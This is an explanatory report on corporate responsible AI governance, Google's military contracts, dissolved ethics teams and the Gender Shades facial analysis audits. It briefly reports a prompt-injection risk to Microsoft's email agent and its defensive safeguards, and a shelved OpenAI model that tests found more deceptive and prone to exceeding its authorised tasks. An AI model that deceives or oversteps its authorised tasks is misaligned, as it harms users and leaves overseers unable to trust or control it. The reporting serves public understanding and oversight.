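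One of the sensitive cases was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. The reviewers worried that outsiders could hijack it by hiding instructions in text it reads. The product team therefore made it flag suspicious text and ask for approval before sending or changing anything. The approval rule has a gap, since the agent need not ask if the user already gave permission in the original instructions, and people often give broad instructions. The agent also refuses to assess individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

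Sometimes a review makes a product less convenient. Testers of Microsoft's image generator, MAI-Image-1, noticed that it might add children unprompted to some scenes, such as people on a trampoline. Microsoft tightened the filter, knowing this would also block some harmless pictures.

In these cases, reviewers changed products. The totals don't show how often that happens, because 450 reviews could end in 100 refusals or none. Horvitz's website and the training page both mention that Microsoft has declined some projects. Customers would learn much more from a yearly count of refusals, delays and redesigns than from the number of reviews.

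### IBM and Google

IBM's programme centres on an AI Ethics Board. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology: The IBM Case Study* (2021) describes how business units appoint "focal points", employees who look for risky projects and refer the difficult ones to the board. This resembles Microsoft's system of champions, but IBM's principles are more commercial. One is that data and the insights drawn from it belong to whoever created the data, which would reassure a client such as a bank before it shares its records.

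Google organises its responsible AI work into four phases of a product's life: research, design, govern and share (Google, 2024). Risk assessment and testing fall mostly in the last two. Both Google and Microsoft now report their progress under the four functions of NIST's risk framework, so their reports increasingly resemble each other. For several years Google's principles, unlike Microsoft's, named things that the company would not build.

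### Google's promise not to build weapons

In September 2017 Google won a contract to work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to help analysts interpret video from about 1,100 drones. The Intercept (2018) reports that the aim was to target air strikes on the Islamic State group more accurately. Google worked through a contractor, which kept Google's name hidden. Google executives described the project as worth only $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

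Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and more than 700 academics signed another. The Intercept reported that nearly a dozen employees resigned, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the number in the dozens. On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

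Six days later the company published its AI principles. Google set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
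- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with the military on matters such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue.

Google's promise was narrower than it sounded. Software like Maven's labels images and people then choose the targets, so Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was analysis. Governments also disagree about which surveillance norms are internationally accepted. Even so, employees and journalists could now quote a public text to executives, and its ban on weapons was easier to cite than its aim to "be socially beneficial".

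On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that this came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Google explained the change in a post titled *Responsible AI*, saying that billions of people now used AI and that governments and standards bodies had published shared frameworks for it. It also said that democracies needed to lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies that shared their values should help to support national security.

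The argument about democracies is serious, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still prefer democracies to have the better ones. The argument about shared frameworks is weaker. ISO's standard, for example, covers how a company manages AI, so a company can follow it while making almost anything. Google kept two of the four limits in a softer form. It said that its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it would weigh benefits against risks. These commitments leave much more to Google's judgement.

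In 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about a thousand. This time Google went ahead, telling staff it was proud to work with the military.

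The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the government. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use. Lawful uses may include a good deal of surveillance, because American agencies can buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it.

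Employees had less power than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' leverage and made it harder for them to organise, and that Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists. Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted similar terms. Refusing the terms could also lose a company business. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products, a decision that Anthropic has challenged in court.

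The old promise might not have prevented the 2026 contract. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so its main purpose is not to injure anyone, and Google could have signed while claiming to keep its word. Alex Turner, a researcher who opposed the deal from inside the company, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Another DeepMind employee, the engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over the company's military contracts, Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google still calls the principles its "north star" in its latest progress report, quoted by PC Gamer.

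### What researchers have found

In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), the Dutch philosopher Paul de Laat looked for evidence that companies act on their AI principles. He searched the web for the activities of 24 companies that had published such principles or joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that companies helped to found. Three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing software tools and giving them away. He concluded that the charge of ethics washing, or using ethical language for show, did not apply to them.

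That is a fair defence of three companies, but the other 21 did poorly, although a web search will miss any work that a company does not publicise. Free tools are also easier to verify than good conduct. Anyone can download a program that compares error rates between groups, but this does not show whether the company that made it used it on its own products, or what the company did about the results.

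For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies and identified three obstacles to that work. Companies organise work around launching products, so anyone who asks for more time is seen as a nuisance. Managers reward what they can measure, and prevented harm is difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships through which ethics staff learn about new projects.

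As a result, these employees often had to rely on persuasion, and took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Google's 2020 dispute with Timnit Gebru is the best-known example of how such conflicts can end. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how common the obstacles are, and frustrated employees may have been more willing to take part. But the obstacles result from how companies set targets and reward managers, so they probably exist in many other firms.

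For *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed and colleagues analysed more than six million articles and 32 million patent citations. They found that most AI firms published little or no research on responsible AI, even though industry dominates conventional AI research. The firms' work covered a narrower range of topics than universities' work, and their patents rarely cited the responsible AI literature.

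The publication result is a convincing measure of what firms share with the rest of the field. It is weaker evidence about their products, since a company can test its hiring software thoroughly without writing a paper. The patents are even harder to interpret, because nobody would patent some sensible uses of the research, such as deciding not to reject applicants automatically.

### What companies report about themselves

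Surveys reach many more companies. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey have asked business leaders outside China about responsible AI two years running.

| Survey result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| Average maturity, from 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| No department mainly responsible for AI governance | 9% | 5% |
| Gaps in knowledge and training are a main obstacle | 51% | 59% |
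| Actively reducing the risk of inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Actively reducing risks to equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |

On the maturity scale, a company at level 2 is still introducing its practices, and one at level 3 has everything necessary in place. The average company therefore has a policy but is some way from applying it fully. Work on fairness fell even as policies were spreading. Companies seem to be putting more effort into errors that annoy customers and less into harms to particular groups.

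The survey method calls for caution, partly because respondents were often assessing their own work. The newer survey covered about 500 organisations, and its respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in it (McKinsey, *State of AI trust in 2026*, 2026). The previous survey had more than 750 respondents (McKinsey, *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*). The fall from 24% to 11% is too large to be chance, but a different mix of companies could account for some of it.

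McKinsey, which sells advice on the subject, also reports that companies with a clear owner for responsible AI had an average maturity score of about 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. Governance is one of the five areas in the score, so a company probably gains points just by appointing an owner, and the difference doesn't prove that the appointment improves anything else.

A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 8% of organisations reported any incidents, the same share as the year before. The respondents may have been thinking of minor errors, or they may have believed in their policies but had little to compare them with.

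A survey of this kind can't show whether employees follow a policy, whether a review ever changed a product, or whether the people affected were treated any better. A researcher could find out more by picking 50 products at random from companies with policies, asking for the review of each, and testing each product independently. In New York, state officials who rechecked published hiring audits found many potential problems that the city had missed. A similar check of companies' accounts of their own programmes might also find problems.

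### Breaking up the teams

In 2022 and 2023, three large companies closed or dispersed teams that worked on responsible AI. Twitter did so in November 2022, when it laid off about half its staff soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Its machine learning ethics team had tested the software that cropped users' photos and found that it slightly favoured white people over Black people, and women over men. Twitter published the finding in 2021 and largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

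Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven by late 2022. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members. Former members said their job had been to show designers how the company's principles applied to products. They had warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods, and said Microsoft launched it in test countries without adopting their proposals. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address their concerns.

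Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, moving most of its members into the group that builds Meta's generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible development there.

Microsoft and Meta both argued, in effect, that the work had moved rather than stopped. There is a good case for moving it. Engineers can ignore a separate ethics team, or meet it only when a product is nearly finished and changes are expensive, whereas a colleague at the next desk can object to a bad idea on the first day. But "we moved it into the product teams" is also what a company would say if it had dropped the work. Four facts would help to tell the difference:

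- Time: whether employees spend as many hours on the work as before, since a responsibility that everyone shares may be one that nobody has time for.
- Independence: whether reviewers now report to the manager whose launch they might delay.
- Authority: whether they can still stop a release, and have done so since the move.
- Results: whether the company still runs the same tests and publishes what it finds.

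Microsoft does fairly well on time and results. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reports that nearly 350 people there were working on responsible AI in May 2023, 129 of them full time, so the seven people it laid off were a small part of the total. It also carried out 450 sensitive use reviews in the latest year, about twice the yearly average for the preceding period. But more reviews do not replace the old team's work, which was helping designers before there was anything to review. Twitter offered little evidence that anyone had taken over its team's work. Independence is the most pressing issue for Meta, since most of the staff joined the group whose products they would be checking.

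Later changes followed the same pattern. In January 2024 *Wired* reported that Google was splitting up the team that reviewed projects against its AI principles and moving some of the reviewers to its trust and safety department. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders left. OpenAI said it would integrate the work across its research. OpenAI's support for this team could be measured, because the company had promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. *Fortune* reported that the team never received it.

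Companies can also replace reviewers with software. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and have people review new and complex ones. This is a reasonable use of reviewers' time if the software recognises which decisions are complex.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees relied on knowing whom to call about a project, and after a reorganisation they have to build those contacts again. A company that moves its ethics staff every two years may therefore weaken their work, even if it moves them in good faith and cuts no jobs.

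### What the leading AI labs do

Developers of the most advanced models now call much of this work safety. Many publish a system card with each major model, a longer version of the model card that describes how the developer tested the model and what problems it found. Several also publish frameworks saying which dangerous abilities would require stronger protections. Google released a new version of its framework on the day it dropped the promise about weapons. That promise concerned how people might use AI, whereas the framework deals with AI systems that might undermine human control.

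A behaviour specification sets out how a model should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a similar document called a constitution. Such a specification would help settle which of the bank's instructions its chatbot should obey. A company's general principles are too vague for this, and its internal standards are mostly instructions for staff.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). Faithfulness is the foundation, so the model should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and should normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of what they value. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style advice, arguing that more capable models need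 judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

This is sensible, because no list of rules can cover every conversation, but it makes the specification harder to use as a check on OpenAI. A tester can easily check whether a chatbot waives fees without approval, but two testers may disagree about whether it showed care. Publishing the specification also doesn't mean the model follows it, which is why the tests in a system card matter.

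Release decisions show whether those tests have consequences. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

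OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a fast-moving market, which is better evidence of a working programme than any set of principles. The loss was limited, however, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell how close other models came to failing.

The decision was also easier than some because it served both safety and sales. Few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Reviewers face a harder decision when a product does what the customer wants but harms someone else, such as a driver whom the police identify or an applicant whom an employer rejects. Microsoft made such a decision when it refused to supply facial recognition for traffic stops.

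## The Algorithmic Justice League and the testing of facial analysis

The Algorithmic Justice League is an American organisation that studies and campaigns against the harm AI does to people. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded it in 2016 while she was a graduate student at MIT. Its most influential work is a pair of audits, which found that commercial software for analysing faces made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with anyone else. The auditors worked from outside the companies that made the software, and several of those companies then improved their products.

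Software can do four different things with a picture of a face, and people often confuse them.

| Task | Question | Example | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a face here? | A camera that follows people's movements | The system ignores someone |
| Classification | What kind of face is it? | Guessing a person's sex or age | The system labels someone wrongly |
| Verification | Do these two pictures show the same person? | Unlocking a phone | The owner can't get in, or a stranger can |
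| Identification | Which person in a database is this? | Comparing a suspect with police photographs | Police investigate the wrong person |

Face recognition means verification and identification. The League's two audits tested classification, which later gave Amazon its best argument against them.

### From an art project to a campaign

Buolamwini came to the subject through an art project. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* describes Upbeat Walls, an installation that let people control coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. The commercial program that tracked their faces was unreliable with darker skin, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the installation. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee that face software had failed to detect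 her until she put on a white mask. She then tried her photograph from a TED talk on several companies' products. Some found no face and others labelled her male, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*.

Joy Buolamwini called the problem "the coded gaze", meaning that software reflects the priorities and prejudices of the people with the power to shape it. The phrase, which echoes the film-criticism term "the male gaze", was also the title of her 2016 short film. In her 2018 spoken-word video "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", she showed companies' software mislabelling famous Black women. One Microsoft product described a photo of Michelle Obama as a "young man". Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) brought the research to a much larger audience through Netflix.

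The League's mission statement, quoted by University of Rochester Libraries, combines public awareness with research that campaigners can use. The two depend on each other. A video of one failure can't show how often the software fails, and a sceptic could suspect Buolamwini of choosing the worst pictures. Error rates counter that suspicion, but few people outside the field would have read them without the films.

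### How Gender Shades tested three products

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how accurately commercial software classified faces as male or female. The products it tested included one from Microsoft, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

They first had to find suitable photographs. Many researchers had built test sets by running face detectors over large collections of pictures and keeping the faces the detectors found. If a detector missed darker faces, they were left out of the test set, and later software could fail on such faces without lowering its score. One widely used set of celebrity photographs was about 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, but nobody had broken down that score by race or sex.

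Buolamwini and Gebru checked two newer sets of face images, IJB-A and Adience, by labelling one picture of each person. The US government had released IJB-A in 2015 as an especially diverse collection. Only about 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women.

| Share of people in the set | IJB-A | Adience | Buolamwini and Gebru's new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
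| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

For the new set, they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Politicians are public figures whose names are known, and government websites publish their photographs under permissive licences. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours.

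Gender Shades sorted people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people in one category can look very different. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun. A dermatologist decided each person's final type, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a mistake of one step usually made no difference. The scale is a rough tool, since three of its six types describe people whom others would see as white. The labels for sex were based on names, titles and appearance. Like the products, they allowed only two options, so the audit could not show how the software treats transgender or non-binary people.

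In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where the systems were developed. None of the three companies had published its accuracy on a standard test of this task.

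### What the averages hid

The products' overall accuracy was about 93.7%, 90.0% and 87.9%, but their error rates differed greatly between groups. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* quotes Buolamwini as saying of the overall figures that "the numbers seem ok".

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
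| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Converting Microsoft's percentages into people shows how the average came out so low.

| Group | People | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 19 |
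| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 56 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 80 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for 70% of the errors. This disparity would have been harder to see in a less balanced set. With the same error rates but IJB-A's mix of people, IBM's overall error would have been about 5.1% and Microsoft's about 2.2%, so Microsoft could have advertised 98% accuracy for software that misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in five.

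Testing by sex alone or skin type alone would also have missed much of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so it did not fail on dark skin in general. Buolamwini told Congress that the worst error rate for women with the darkest skin was about 47%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

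Because poorer photographs could have explained the higher error rates on African portraits, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few to measure their error rate precisely, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The cause is less certain, but Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin type may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training pictures.

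### The second audit

The auditors borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the manufacturer before the public. They sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

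| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in about six months. Microsoft cut its errors on darker-skinned women by more than 90%, so the gap had not been an unavoidable result of how cameras record dark skin. Overall accuracy also rose, so the companies did not have to accept worse results for other people.

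There is good evidence that the first audit caused these repairs. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and the gains were largest in the group the audit had singled out. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody tested them in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point.

The companies may also have prepared their software for the test, in which case the improvement might be smaller on other pictures. They did not have the auditors' set of portraits, but the paper described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it. The second audit also left out faces that the software failed to detect, although the project began because software could not detect a face.

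### Amazon's objections

Amazon criticised the second audit as soon as it appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called it misleading in the company's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected mainly that the audit tested classification, whereas the police use recognition, a separate feature with different technology and training data. He said that the recognition feature produced no false matches when Amazon compared photographs of parliamentarians with a million other faces.

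Wood was right that an error rate for guessing sex is not an error rate for identifying suspects. Some journalists had confused the two, as ITIF, an American technology think tank, complained in its *Note to Press* (2019). Buolamwini replied that companies should test every face-analysis system for bias, and that police can use a guess about sex to narrow a search. This is a good reason to test classification, but it doesn't show that recognition has the same fault.

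Wood also objected that the auditors had ignored confidence scores, the software's estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. Amazon advised police to use only matches scoring at least 99%. But a sheriff's office in Oregon, an Amazon customer, said it neither set nor used such a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office added that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

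A confidence threshold can also make a product look fairer than it is. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, but it counted only answers above 99% confidence. The first audit had found that IBM's software gave its lowest confidence scores to darker-skinned women, so leaving out uncertain answers removes many of the cases in which it works poorly for them.

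Amazon also said that it had updated the software in November 2018, after the audit, and that its own test on more than 12,000 pictures had found no significant difference between six ethnic groups. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version and pointed out that outsiders could not judge the test without knowing more about the pictures. Amazon's post gives no results for women of each ethnic group, the comparison that had mattered most in both audits.

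In April 2019, 26 researchers defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling the software to the police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that the group included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that the researchers warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answers too much. Amazon's assurance that a human officer always makes the decision is weaker if officers tend to trust the software too much.

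### NIST's tests of face recognition

In December 2019, the American standards agency NIST published a direct test of face recognition, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. In it, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) remarked that many people had used the studies of sex classification to condemn face recognition, which those studies had not tested. NIST ran 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people.

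A recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity passes a threshold, the program reports a match. Operators usually set one threshold for everyone, so if the program gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers in one group, that group will get more false matches.

Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100. In the best-quality photographs, which came from applications for immigration benefits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the difference. In American police photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian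 people. Women had more false matches than men.

Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups, usually by a factor below three, and depended on the quality of the photograph. In police photographs, which officers take with standard equipment, white and Black people had the lowest rates. In pictures taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates. Better lighting and cameras can therefore reduce missed matches, but the large differences in false matches appeared even in good photographs.

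A false match on a stolen phone harms the owner by letting the thief in, while a false match in a police search can lead to an innocent person's arrest. NIST found higher rates of false matches for Black women in searches of a whole database, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). This supports the League's general concern, though Amazon could still say that NIST had not tested its product.

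Developers' results varied widely around the averages. A few very accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false matches between groups. The technology has also improved since then. Grother has shown that one American developer's rate of missed matches fell between 2017 and 2026, but warns that organisations may keep using old algorithms. NIST also maintains a table of error rates by age, sex and race, *FRTE Demographics*, which it last updated in March 2025.

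In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of software that police use to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Seven years earlier, Gender Shades had also found the highest error rates among darker-skinned women.

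*The Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, which was a partial remedy, but lowered it again when forces complained of losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The government said it had bought a new algorithm that independent tests had found to have no significant bias.

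### What followed, and how much the audits caused

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its product, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it.

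After the first audit, IBM and Microsoft repaired their software and kept it on the market for two more years. Amazon disputed the second audit and kept selling for 17 months. All three companies then stopped these sales within four days of one another, during nationwide protests against police violence. Given this timing, the claim in Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's biography *Dr Joy Buolamwini* that the research "compelled" them to stop is too strong.

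Others had been pressing the companies too, including Amazon's own workers, its shareholders and more than 70 civil rights groups, according to ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Amazon Employees*. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with police photographs, and the software falsely matched 28 of the members. The Algorithmic Justice League's own account, *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, is more careful than the biography and gives the murder and growing opposition to surveillance as the background to the companies' decisions.

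The audits still contributed, because shareholders, civil rights groups and senators had cited them in letters about police use of the technology. When the protests came, executives already knew the evidence and could not easily call the complaint speculative. The companies probably gave up this product rather than another because of the audits, though the protests determined the timing. Microsoft later went further and announced that it would retire software for guessing people's sex, the task tested in the original audit.

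In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition, and Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and other cities followed. Campaigners cited the error rates in debates over these bans, but San Francisco's ban also applied to accurate software, so accuracy cannot have been the only concern. Police can easily evade such bans. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police elsewhere to run searches for them.

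In 2022 the American tax agency, the IRS, dropped a plan to make people send a video of their face to a private company, ID.me, before they could open an online tax account. Buolamwini and other campaigners had objected, as had senators from both parties, and ID.me's chief executive had admitted that the company also searched faces against a database, having earlier said that it did not. In February the IRS said it would stop requiring face recognition, and it soon offered a video interview as an alternative. The League's influence is hard to separate from that of the senators, who had much more power over the agency.

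### Face scans at airports

The League now campaigns against face scans at American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares travellers' faces with the photographs on their identity documents. This is verification, the less worrying kind of facial recognition, and travellers on domestic flights may refuse it. The League encourages them to refuse and collects accounts of how officers respond. It published these accounts in a 2025 report.

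In May 2025 a federal oversight board found that the TSA does not clearly tell travellers they can refuse a face scan, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*. The TSA's own tests had also found a gap in match rates for Black travellers. A widely repeated claim is that officers tell only 1% of passengers about their right to refuse. In *TSA's face scan is two programs*, van der Velde (2026) traced this figure to an advocacy group's survey, although others had credited it to the government. People who answer such surveys may be unusually unhappy with their treatment, so the board's finding is better evidence. Hundreds of airports now scan travellers who have not signed up for it.

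In 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published a summary of an audit of the programme. Cope and Ladun (2026) report in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* that the audit found the agency did not protect passengers' data properly. *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that the part of the audit on whether the system works is classified. Buolamwini and Gebru could test Microsoft's software because anyone could buy access to it. Outsiders cannot repeat their method on a government system that is closed to the public, so the League can study how TSA officers behave but not how often the TSA's software is wrong.

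### Whether to repair face recognition or refuse it

The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell facial recognition, favours repairing the technology. It argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that bias can't be inherent in face recognition if the best algorithms have no detectable demographic gaps. The association has a commercial interest, but NIST's results do support this point. Repair also helps people whom faulty software shuts out. Buolamwini told Congress about a New Zealand man of Asian descent whose passport photograph was rejected because an automated checker registered his open eyes as closed. A more accurate checker would have helped him, but so would a human reviewer.

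Improving the software can compromise privacy, however, because companies need more pictures of the people it fails on. IBM got them by building a dataset from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition. The League itself no longer distributes its parliamentarians' portraits, because European privacy law now protects many of them.

Software that is equally accurate for every group will also make more mistakes about the groups that police scan more often. Suppose it wrongly matches one person in 1,000, whatever their race. If officers scan 50,000 people in one neighbourhood and 5,000 in another of the same size, they will get about 50 false matches in the first and five in the second. A fairness metric that compares error rates would show no disparity, because the rate is the same in both neighbourhoods.

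Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when police use it to search crowds. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, including ten the police want. If the software finds all ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, it will produce ten correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so 91% of the alerts will be wrong. Police in South Wales reported the same percentage for 2017 and 2018, with more than 2,400 false alerts. In her testimony, Buolamwini called this percentage a false positive rate, but it is the share of alerts that were wrong.

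Developers can reduce all these errors, so the stronger case for refusing the technology permanently concerns correct matches. As with number-plate cameras, greater accuracy gives the police more power over the people they identify, such as everyone at a protest. Buolamwini told Congress that people can abuse face software "regardless of accuracy", and she made the same point about civil liberties on her blog, according to Internet Health Report. Written testimony published by House Oversight Democrats adds that weak technical standards could become "checkbox certification", letting sellers call a product safe and fair without considering how customers will use it.

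American immigration enforcement is a recent test of this argument. In early 2026, thousands of federal agents took part in a campaign in Minnesota that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. They carried Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion article opposing the campaign, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that such searches extend surveillance to citizens as well as immigrants, and that Black migrants suffer most. Their objection does not depend on the app's error rate, because a more accurate app would not help someone who stays indoors to avoid the agents. According to a government document that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025, people could not decline a scan.

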